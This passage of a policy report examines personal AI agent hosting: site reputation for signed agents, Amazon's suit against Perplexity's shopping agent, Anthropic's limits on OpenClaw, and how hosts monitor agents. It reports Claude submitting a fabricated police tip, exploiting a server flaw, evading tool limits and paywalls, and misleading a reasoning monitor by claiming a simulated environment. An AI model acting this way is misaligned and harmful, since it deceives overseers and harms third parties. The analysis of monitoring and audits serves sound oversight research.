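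This creates the same volume problem that small mail servers have. Suppose Maria's agent makes 20 signed visits to each of 50 sites and never causes trouble. Each site has a record of only its own 20 visits, which are compatible with an abuse rate as high as 14%. Anyone who could combine the records of all 1,000 visits could lower that upper limit to 0.3%.

Cloudflare is well placed to do this because it can check signatures for many sites at once. A combined record would help Maria's agent earn trust sooner. It would also give one company a history of the sites she uses and make that company's opinion of her agent matter even more. A large host needs this help less because it sends enough traffic to build a record at each major site separately.

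With anonymous credentials, Maria wouldn't need a record of her own. Sites would judge the anchor by the behaviour of everyone it had endorsed, so her agent could benefit from the anchor's good reputation on its first visit. But the anchor would find it hard to protect that reputation. If one of its customers abused the railway's site, the railway couldn't tell which one, so the anchor wouldn't know whom to expel. Meta, by contrast, can expel an abusive Muse user after a complaint. The anchor would have to rely on careful vetting before it endorses anyone, and on limits to the damage any one customer can do.

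A record matters less at the railway, which can use the Hashed User ID to block Maria's account if something goes wrong. It matters most at sites that sell to guests or let strangers post messages, where one bad visit can do a lot of damage and there may be no account to block.

No one appears to have measured whether sites treat a signed request from an unknown domain any better than an unsigned one. Someone could test this by sending the same requests from one home connection, half signed with a new key and half unsigned, and counting the refusals and challenges. If the signature made no difference, a small host would gain little from Web Bot Auth until sites accepted registries or anchors open to everyone.

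## Amazon against Perplexity, and other refusals of outside agents

Some companies have gone further than changing a setting at Cloudflare. Amazon sued to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, and Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, though it later partly reversed the decision. Both companies sell products that compete with the agents they refused, so their stated reasons need checking.

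Each case can be judged by whether the company showed that outside agents caused a security harm, whether a narrower measure would have dealt with that harm, and whether the company gained commercially by refusing. A gain proves little by itself, because a justified rule can also be profitable. It is more telling if the company showed no harm and passed over a narrower measure.

### What Comet did on Amazon

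Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. Suppose Maria asks the Assistant to find a suitcase on Amazon. Comet runs on her own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeals court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The Assistant can also log in to her account and start a purchase.

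Comet is therefore partly hosted and partly self-hosted. The browser and network address are Maria's, while Perplexity's servers determine what to click. Amazon sees roughly what it would see if she ran OpenClaw in her home browser.

Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agent, and that Perplexity later switched it back on and disguised it as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a line in each web request that names the software, which would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

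Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and filed its complaint on November 4, 2025. The complaint relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove under the CFAA that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The cost of investigating and responding to the access counts as a loss, so Amazon did not have to show that any customer had lost money.

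### Two courts, two answers

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The main question was whether Perplexity needs Amazon's permission as well as Maria's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Chesney found Comet's access unauthorised regardless of the user's permission. She followed *Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept entering users' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook had told it to stop.

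Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the case. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Perplexity, as did EFF jointly with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

On August 4 a panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word as meaning a person or a company (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. On that reading Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so the question of whose permission it needed no longer mattered. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose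 ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent, and they added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon asked the court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

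Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstates the ruling by concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar traffic from such agents. The panel interpreted two laws on an incomplete record and expressly left other claims open. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably close Maria's account for using Comet, and the ruling does not oblige it to serve an agent it detects.

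The ruling may help agents that run at home more than those on a company's servers, because the judges emphasised that users reached Amazon through their own computers. Muse and Dots browse from machines that Meta and OpenAI run, so a court could more easily find that the company, not the user, is accessing the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published and commented on McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers and relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users, and at some point to treat the maker as responsible, though no court has yet decided where that point is for personal agents.

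### Amazon's reasons and Perplexity's reply

Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy vulnerabilities, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also objected to Comet disguising itself.

The privacy concern is reasonable. A screenshot of an Amazon page may show Maria's address or past orders, and the Assistant sends it to another company. Strangers write product reviews, so someone could plant a prompt injection in one. The complaint about worse shopping also has some merit, because a customer whose agent orders the wrong suitcase will probably return it to Amazon and may blame Amazon.

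But these are mostly risks, and neither ruling seems to have depended on a customer losing money or data because of Comet. Maria also chose to install it, and she can judge for herself whether to show Perplexity her orders. EFF supports Perplexity on this point and argues that users operate the tool. The argument is weaker when her agent's mistakes harm Amazon or other customers.

Amazon could in principle have taken narrower measures. It could have let identified agents search and fill a basket but asked Maria to confirm each payment herself, kept agents away from pages with addresses and passwords, or suspended individual accounts after fraud. The first two measures work much better if the agent identifies itself, which Perplexity refused to do, so Perplexity is partly to blame for the lack of a compromise. But Amazon had already announced that it would admit none of Perplexity's agents,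 so identifying the Assistant would only have made it easier to block.

Amazon has a strong commercial motive for refusing outside agents. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises Perplexity's reply that Amazon wants to suppress a competing AI product that undermines its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for a prominent place in search results. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable suitcase has no reason to prefer a sponsored one. Amazon also launched its own shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, and in 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Perplexity has a commercial interest too, since every purchase through Comet brings it closer to customers who would otherwise deal only with Amazon.

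### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw

The owner of a self-hosted agent can usually connect it to a company's model either by paying for each token through the company's API, the programming interface for outside software, or by signing in with a monthly subscription, which has a fixed price and usage limits. In early 2026 many OpenClaw users ran their agents on Claude subscriptions, some of which cost only $20 a month.

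Anthropic changed its position on this several times during the year. The table draws on Anthropic's own pages and several news reports, including a Chinese article from 凤凰网, *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), which covers most of the events up to June.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Changed its servers, so that OpenClaw and several outside coding tools stopped working with subscriptions |
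| Mid-February | Revised its terms to limit subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai |
| April 4 | Stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw and similar software, but let users pay by the token |
| May | Announced a separate monthly credit for agents, due to start in June |
| June 15 | Paused that plan about two hours after it was supposed to take effect |
| October 7 | Gave subscribers to its Max, Ultra and Team plans monthly API credits |
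| November 18 | Began testing a way for users to pay for an outside app's use of Claude from their own account |

Anthropic's stated reasons in April were load and cost. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny, who announced the change, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email to customers that mentioned "an outsized strain on our systems". Neither reason concerns prompt injection, malicious skills or exposed gateways, although OpenClaw had problems with all three.

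The strain was probably real. A flat price works if most subscribers use much less than their limit, but an agent can run all day and night. Anthropic had also tightened the limits on its own users at busy times. But a limit on tokens per subscriber would have addressed the load without singling out other companies' software. Changes to that software could also have reduced the load. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote later in April that he had turned off features that used too many tokens, such as the "heartbeat" that regularly wakes the agent, for people who connected through Anthropic's command-line program. He did this after Cherny said publicly that connecting this way was allowed, and he complained that Anthropic still blocked some of OpenClaw's instructions to the model.

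Axios points out that charging by the token gives Anthropic more control over its prices and margins. It also makes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents cheaper than competing software that calls the same model. Steinberger's move to OpenAI gave Anthropic another reason not to subsidise OpenClaw, though nothing shows that this influenced the decision. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex is among the subscriptions that can still power an agent, along with plans from three Chinese companies, according to OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, *Anthropic*.

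By the end of the year OpenClaw could use a Claude subscription again, but only indirectly. The same guide tells users to install Claude Code on the machine that runs OpenClaw and sign in there, so that OpenClaw can pass its requests to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), this kind of use counts towards the subscription's ordinary limits "for now".

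Software that signs in directly seems to get different treatment. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reports that when a Claude account was connected to Pi, another agent program, in July, Anthropic charged for each token on top of the subscription. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June notice, which says that third-party apps also draw on subscription limits. It fits better with Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, which forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their apps or sending requests through their users' subscriptions.

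Those terms also restrict small hosts. A company may install an unmodified copy of Claude Code on its servers for customers, but each customer must use their own account, and the company may not pay for or resell the usage. A small host therefore can't offer an agent built on Claude Code for a monthly price that includes the model. To do that, it would have to build the agent on the API and pay by the token. Meta owns the model behind Muse, so it can set whatever price it likes.

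### What paying by the token costs

How much the price changes depends mostly on how heavily the agent is used and which model it calls. A Forrester analyst who used OpenClaw for coding, reviewing documents and sorting files calculated a cost of $25 to $50 a day after the April change, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, the analyst calls this unacceptable but admits to being a demanding user.

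No one seems to have published figures for a typical user, so an example has to do. Suppose Maria's agent calls the model 100 times a day, sending 20,000 tokens and getting back 300 each time. That makes 2 million tokens of input and 30,000 of output a day. OpenClaw gives the API price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the daily cost is

2 × $4 + 0.03 × $20 = $8.60.

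Much of the input is the same from one call to the next, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input it has recently stored in a cache. Storing the input costs $5 per million tokens. The table shows how caching affects the cost, and how the cost changes if Maria picks the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Model | Input read from the cache | Cost per day | Cost over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
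| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | $8.60 | $258 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | $1.96 | $59 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None | $0.22 | $6 |

A 90% rate is optimistic for an agent that works in short bursts, because the stored input expires after five minutes. Even at that rate, $20 a month would buy only about 34 Opus calls a day. Haiku would cost Maria less than a subscription, but a cheaper model may make more mistakes and be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

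In October, Anthropic introduced API credits of $100 or $200 a month for individual Max subscribers, according to its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. The credits would cover Maria's agent if the cache works well, but people on the $20 Pro plan get nothing. The payment system that Anthropic began testing in November makes outside apps easier to connect but not cheaper to run. It lets users set a monthly spending limit, capped at $50 while an app is in testing, according to 钛媒体's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算*.

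These rules don't depend on where the agent runs. Maria would pay the same for the model whether she ran her agent at home or on a rented server, and Anthropic doesn't stop her from doing either. But if the same model is much cheaper inside its maker's own agent, many people will choose that agent whether or not they think it is safer.

### Enrolling an agent to make payments

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for shopping agents could create a similar difficulty at the checkout, because agents need approval first. Meta can enrol once for all Muse users, while Maria would have to enrol for a single agent. It isn't clear that either card network would accept an individual with no company and no record of payments.

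So far this is more a potential barrier than an actual one. A self-hosted agent can still use a card that Maria has saved in her railway account, and the railway sees an ordinary payment. She could also pay through a wallet from an enrolled company and keep the rest of the agent at home. Enrolment would start to push people towards large hosts if merchants refused payments from agents outside the schemes and the wallets accepted only well-known agents.

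Security is a more convincing reason here than in the other two cases, because card fraud is common and merchants often bear the loss. But the argument lacks evidence that self-hosted agents cause more fraud than other customers do. Maria's bank could limit the risk with a spending limit or a confirmation on her phone, without knowing anything about her agent. The card networks would gain from compulsory enrolment, because it would let them control which agents can shop.

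### Security or competition?

The limits on Claude subscriptions were about capacity and price, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. Even if OpenClaw had no security flaws and never obeyed a planted instruction, it would still use as many tokens, and Anthropic would have had the same reason to charge more for it. The limits favoured Anthropic's own software, whether or not Anthropic intended them to.

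A perfectly safe Comet that identified itself would remove most of Amazon's security objections, but it would still pass over sponsored products and compete with Rufus. Amazon seems to have refused for both security and competitive reasons, and competition probably mattered more. The security risks are real, but they don't explain why Amazon ruled out all of Perplexity's agents in advance instead of setting conditions for them. The terms Amazon offers other agents would be better evidence of its motives. The security argument would look very weak if Amazon admitted an outside agent that paid it a commission and had the same access to customers' accounts, and much stronger if it refused every agent that sends account data to another company, including its business partners' agents.

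A spam filter usually lets through a sender with a good record, but neither refusal works quite that way. A good record would not have helped Perplexity much, because Amazon objected to any other company's agent in its store. Meta and OpenAI could face the same objection, however well they police their users. Such refusals push people towards the refusing company's own agent or one whose maker has a deal with that company, and a small host is unlikely to be offered such a deal.

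## Oversight: what few hosts make easier and what they put at risk

If most agents end up on a few large hosts, anyone who wants to prevent or investigate harm will have fewer hosts to check. A regulator could ask one company about millions of agents. But that company would also hold detailed records of its users' private lives, and the regulator would have to trust it to search those records honestly and well.

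### What a host can do about a misbehaving agent

Suppose a fraudster sets up 300 agents and has each one post a false review of the same hotel in Lyon. If all of them run on one host, the host can:

- look up what each agent read, wrote and did, if it keeps logs
- notice that 300 accounts gave nearly the same instruction, although each looks harmless alone
- suspend all 300 accounts within minutes
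- fix the software for every user at once, if the fraudster exploited a flaw in it
- tell a consumer protection agency who opened and paid for the accounts.

If the fraudster runs 300 copies of OpenClaw on servers from a dozen companies, the review site sees the reviews but not the instructions behind them. Each server company can shut down its own customers' machines, but someone must first trace the reviews to those machines. OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but the fraudster has no reason to install it.

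An honest owner such as Maria needs a host less, because she can read her agent's log and switch the agent off herself. But she cannot compare her agent with other people's, so if it sends one odd message that thousands of other agents are also sending, she will not see the pattern from her own log.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and assesses three ways to increase it. An agent identifier shows a website that it is dealing with an agent and, in some versions, which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can step in. Activity logs record that activity for later review.

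Logs matter most for harm that is slow or diffuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates for a company over many years. If the agent is biased, the worst effects may show only when somebody looks across the many companies that use such agents, so one employer's log would not be enough.

The paper uses "deployer" for the party that runs an AI system and offers it to users, which is close to what a host is. A deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a railway whose site the agent uses sees only what happens on that site. The host is therefore the obvious place for monitoring and logs. However, the paper calls for more research into how to limit the effects of these measures on privacy and the concentration of power, and does not call for adopting them immediately.

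When Maria runs her own agent, there is no separate deployer. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest working with compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, at least when agents are run on a large scale. That would cover the fraudster's rented servers but not Maria's laptop. This gap is tolerable for harms that depend on volume, such as spam, because one laptop has limited capacity, but it is more worrying for harms that a single capable agent could cause, such as breaking into a company's network.

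*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) focuses on shared systems outside the agents, similar to the protocol that encrypts web traffic. These systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. They could cover self-hosted agents too. Web Bot Auth already does a little of the linking. Remedying harm looks much harder without a host, because somebody has to be able to stop the agent.

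### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a useful test of how much full records help, because the company ran both the model and the software around it and could see everything its agents did.

On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

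Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic took about nine more days to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

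Without the log, probably nobody would have traced the tip. If Maria's OpenClaw agent had sent it, the police would have had an anonymous message and no company to call. But the log helped the police only after somebody at Anthropic looked at it. An identifier attached to the request could have let the police website identify the tip as coming from an AI agent on the first day.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company was assessing its own models, but nothing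 in the published cases contradicts it.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed machines, which suggests that even one company's agents can be too scattered to supervise properly. In Anthropic's tests, new safeguards blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests are weaker evidence that the safeguards would block unfamiliar ones.

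### Searching 481 million transcripts

An earlier investigation shows how hard large records are to search. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, complete records of what a model read, wrote and did, for signs that Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests. It found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for outside investigators, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

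It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work, so a host of this size has to use AI to monitor its AI systems.

An agent can mislead the AI that monitors it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor was misled by this claim and missed the incident. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) had warned that such reasoning may not reflect what an agent is doing. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did better.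 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops an attempted escape from a test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in the classifiers concerned with chemical and biological weapons.

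Misuse is also hard to monitor because it is rare, so even a very good monitor can raise mostly false alerts. If a host has ten million users whose agents each do 20 tasks a day, it handles 200 million tasks a day. If one task in a million is harmful, 200 of those are harmful. A very good monitor might catch 90% of them and wrongly flag only one harmless task in 10,000. It would raise about 20,180 alerts a day, of which 180 would be real. Staff would have to review more than a hundred alerts, on average, to find each harmful task.

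### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, which tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

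They had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on a host's published account could, like the public, easily overestimate the host's monitoring.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Both the review and the incidents mostly concern what models do inside the company or in tests, and a host may watch its customers' agents more or less closely than its own. But the evidence shows that a company with complete records, skilled staff and a strong interest in safety can still take months to find a problem. Full records make oversight possible, but somebody has to search them, know what to look for and be willing to report it. Bot Mutiny also repeats a report that Google's Gemini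 got into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after a newspaper asked.

### The White House commitments

Concentration makes it easier to reach an agreement because the main companies are few enough to negotiate together. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their first deadlines came in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do.

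| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

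The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh now that the companies have promised outside auditors, but each company chooses its own auditors.

None of the five commitments mentions agents or hosting. They apply to Meta and OpenAI, which run Muse and Dots, but an auditor could examine only the models and never ask how long Meta keeps a user's logs. Many other companies involved with personal agents did not sign, including Perplexity, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon both rent out servers, and Amazon has its own shopping agents. The Chinese cloud companies where scans found about half of the exposed OpenClaw installations did not sign either, nor did the Chinese makers of leading open-weight models.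 The commitments also don't cover small hosts or people like Maria.

Holding small hosts to the same oversight duties as large ones would be expensive for them. If an audit cost $500,000, a host with ten million users would pay 5 cents per user, while a host with 1,000 users would pay $500 per user. A strict audit rule could therefore push agents onto large hosts even if websites treated agents from all hosts equally.

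### Which layer gives oversight its grip

Even when an agent's software runs at home, others can still observe the agent. The table shows who besides Maria can watch or stop her agent at each layer.

| Layer | Hosted agent | Self-hosted, with a company's model | Self-hosted, with a local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The host or its model supplier | The model company | Nobody |
| Software | The host | Nobody | Nobody |
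| Browser and network address | The host | Her internet provider, or a browser company if she rents one | The same |
| Identity | The host, if it signs requests | A key registry, if she uses one | The same |
| Tools and accounts | The railway, her bank and her mail provider | The same | The same |

The model company has the best view of a self-hosted agent of any outsider, because it sees most of what the agent reads and every step it decides to take. It can look for the same misuse across many customers, and it can close an account, which stops the agent until the owner connects another model. In the hotel example, it might well notice 300 copies of OpenClaw asking for similar reviews. But the fraudster could divide the work among several model companies, and no company could tell from the prompts alone whether Maria had approved a purchase.

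A model company can also help find the owner of an agent that has caused harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that uses marker texts called canaries. An investigator puts a canary where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the text to the model, and the model company searches its records for the account that received it. An unusual string of words works almost perfectly if the owner isn't trying to hide. For owners who are, the paper proposes canaries that carry their signal in the meaning of the text, so that they survive paraphrasing and filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task. The method requires no advance registration, so Maria would not have to identify herself to every site she visits.

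If Maria runs an open-weight model on her own machine, there is no hosting company to search its records or close her account, and nobody can take back the model she downloaded. The websites, the bank and the mail provider can still block her, but each sees only what the agent does on its own service.

For now, model size limits how many people can escape oversight this way. The largest open-weight models need more memory than most home computers have, so many people who want one will rent hardware or pay a company to run it. A company that runs the model could monitor how it is used, much as Anthropic could. One that only rents out hardware would know who pays and could switch the machine off, but would not normally read what is on it. As models that fit on a home computer improve, oversight through the model layer will cover less.

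### What the records reveal

Chan and colleagues compare the monitoring of agents to how employers supervise staff and shareholders supervise managers. They accept that visibility measures raise privacy concerns but consider the measures necessary for governing agents. The comparison works less well for a personal agent. Unlike an employer reading a clerk's work records, anyone who reads the log of Maria's agent learns about her personally.

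A user's mail provider already has her mail, her bank has her payments and the railway has records of her trips. The agent's log combines all of these with her instructions, which often include her reasons. The log might show that she went to Lyon to see a specialist, did not want her employer to know and, on the same day, asked the agent to find a cheaper lawyer.

Monitoring also exposes innocent users. In the example with ten million users, staff would look at about 20,000 harmless tasks every day. A host could limit this exposure by showing staff only the flagged step and deleting other records after a few weeks. But if Anthropic had kept logs for only 60 days, the record of the false police tip would have been deleted before the company found it. A host that shortens the period to protect privacy will lose the evidence of some slow or well-hidden harm.

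### Pressure on a single company

A host that can answer a regulator's questions can also answer those of other authorities. If a government wanted the names of everyone whose agent had booked travel to a protest, it could get most of them from one or two large hosts. If the same people's agents were spread over 10,000 hosts in many countries, the government would need thousands of orders and could not compel some of the hosts to comply. It could still get the bookings from the railway, but the railway would not know why people were travelling.

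It could also order a host to change what agents do. Users would easily notice if an agent refused to book certain trips, but it would be harder to catch one that falsely claimed there were no seats left, and every user of the host could get the same false answer. A company might do something similar for its own benefit. Chan and colleagues worry that agents could subtly favour their developers, as large online platforms have favoured their own products.

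A large host can also fail in more ordinary ways. If it goes down or suspends people by mistake, its users may lose their agents, the agents' memory and any unfinished tasks at once, just as one successful injection could affect them all.

### When the overseer depends on the company

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. Anthropic's willingness to let such a critical review appear is some evidence of good faith. But a veto right matters even when unused, because readers cannot know whether a company that holds one would allow a review with worse findings.

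The terms have since improved. Anthropic gave METR far more private information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact that information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents under an eight-week agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Extending the agreement requires Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

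In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The October review suggests that METR can still be critical, but the point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law gives bank supervisors powers that the bank cannot take away.

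A government can depend on a host too. If one company held most of the records and employed most of the people who understood them, officials might have little choice but to accept its explanations. With several large hosts, they could at least compare one company's figures with another's.

### Keeping some oversight without one large record

One compromise is to let users keep the logs. Maria's agent would store a full record on her own machine, and she would hand over the relevant part if the railway accused her of fraud. To make it easier to detect if she deleted or altered the record, her software would calculate a short code, called a cryptographic fingerprint, from the day's log each evening and send only the code to an outside service. If she changed the log later, it would no longer match the code. This would protect her privacy well and help settle disputes, but it could not show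 that the log was complete to begin with, and nobody could search across users for the hotel fraudster.

Monitoring does not always require a central record either. In the version of Muse that Meta cannot read, the Sentinel could in principle block a suspicious action without sending Meta the details. Meta would then know less about attacks on its users and find it harder to improve the checks.

Auditors can also learn a lot without reading anyone's mail. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving AI systems test tasks. An auditor could open ordinary accounts and have the agents run errands on test websites. If the agents took no harmful action in about 3,000 tasks, the same arithmetic as for Maria's mail would put the rate of harmful actions on such tasks below 0.1%. One such test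 could cover a host with millions of users. Testing 10,000 differently configured small hosts to the same standard would take 30 million tasks, though an auditor could learn something about many of them by testing OpenClaw's default settings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies that matter most here, set a precedent by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

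Lawmakers could instead put duties on websites, banks and other services. They could require banks to confirm large payments with the customer, and police tip forms to check whether the sender is an agent. Such rules would protect people from every kind of agent, including one on a local open-weight model that no host or model company can see. They would also cost small websites money. Some sites might respond by admitting only agents from companies they know, which would push users towards large hosts. Confirming the payment or the account avoids much of this problem, because the site does not need to know who runs the agent.

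Legal duties on a few model companies would reach most self-hosted agents. A law could require the companies to keep prompts for a limited time and to search them for a canary, a planted piece of text, when a court or regulator asks. This would be much less intrusive than reading everyone's prompts, but the companies would still have to store everyone's prompts to find one person's. Someone planning harm could also switch to an open-weight model, which would leave the companies holding records mostly about people like Maria.

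## Market power: how concentrated agent hosting is and what it gives the hosts

Nobody can yet say how concentrated agent hosting is, because Meta, OpenAI and OpenClaw publish different kinds of numbers or none at all. The servers that connect agents to outside tools are easier to measure, and one study found most of them behind a single company's network. Much of a host's power also depends on how hard it is for users to leave, which market shares don't measure.

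### Who runs the tool servers

An agent can buy a train ticket by clicking through a railway's website or by sending requests to a server that the railway sets up for agents. Many such servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, such as a train search, with a description of each.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 remote MCP servers. The sample comprised all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers: those ranked 1–50, 201–250 and 1,001–1,050 by use. Sohail could reach only 76, of which 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network. That gives a concentration index (HHI) of 7,360 out of 10,000, about four times the US threshold for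 a highly concentrated market.

Much of this result comes from the sample. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all on the same Smithery domain. The shared domain suggests that all 56 were on Cloudflare's network. If so, only 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry were on it. The first figure in the table is Sohail's, and the other two follow from the study's counts.

| What the index measures | Servers | HHI |
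|---|---|---|
| Networks, both directories | 76 | 7,360 |
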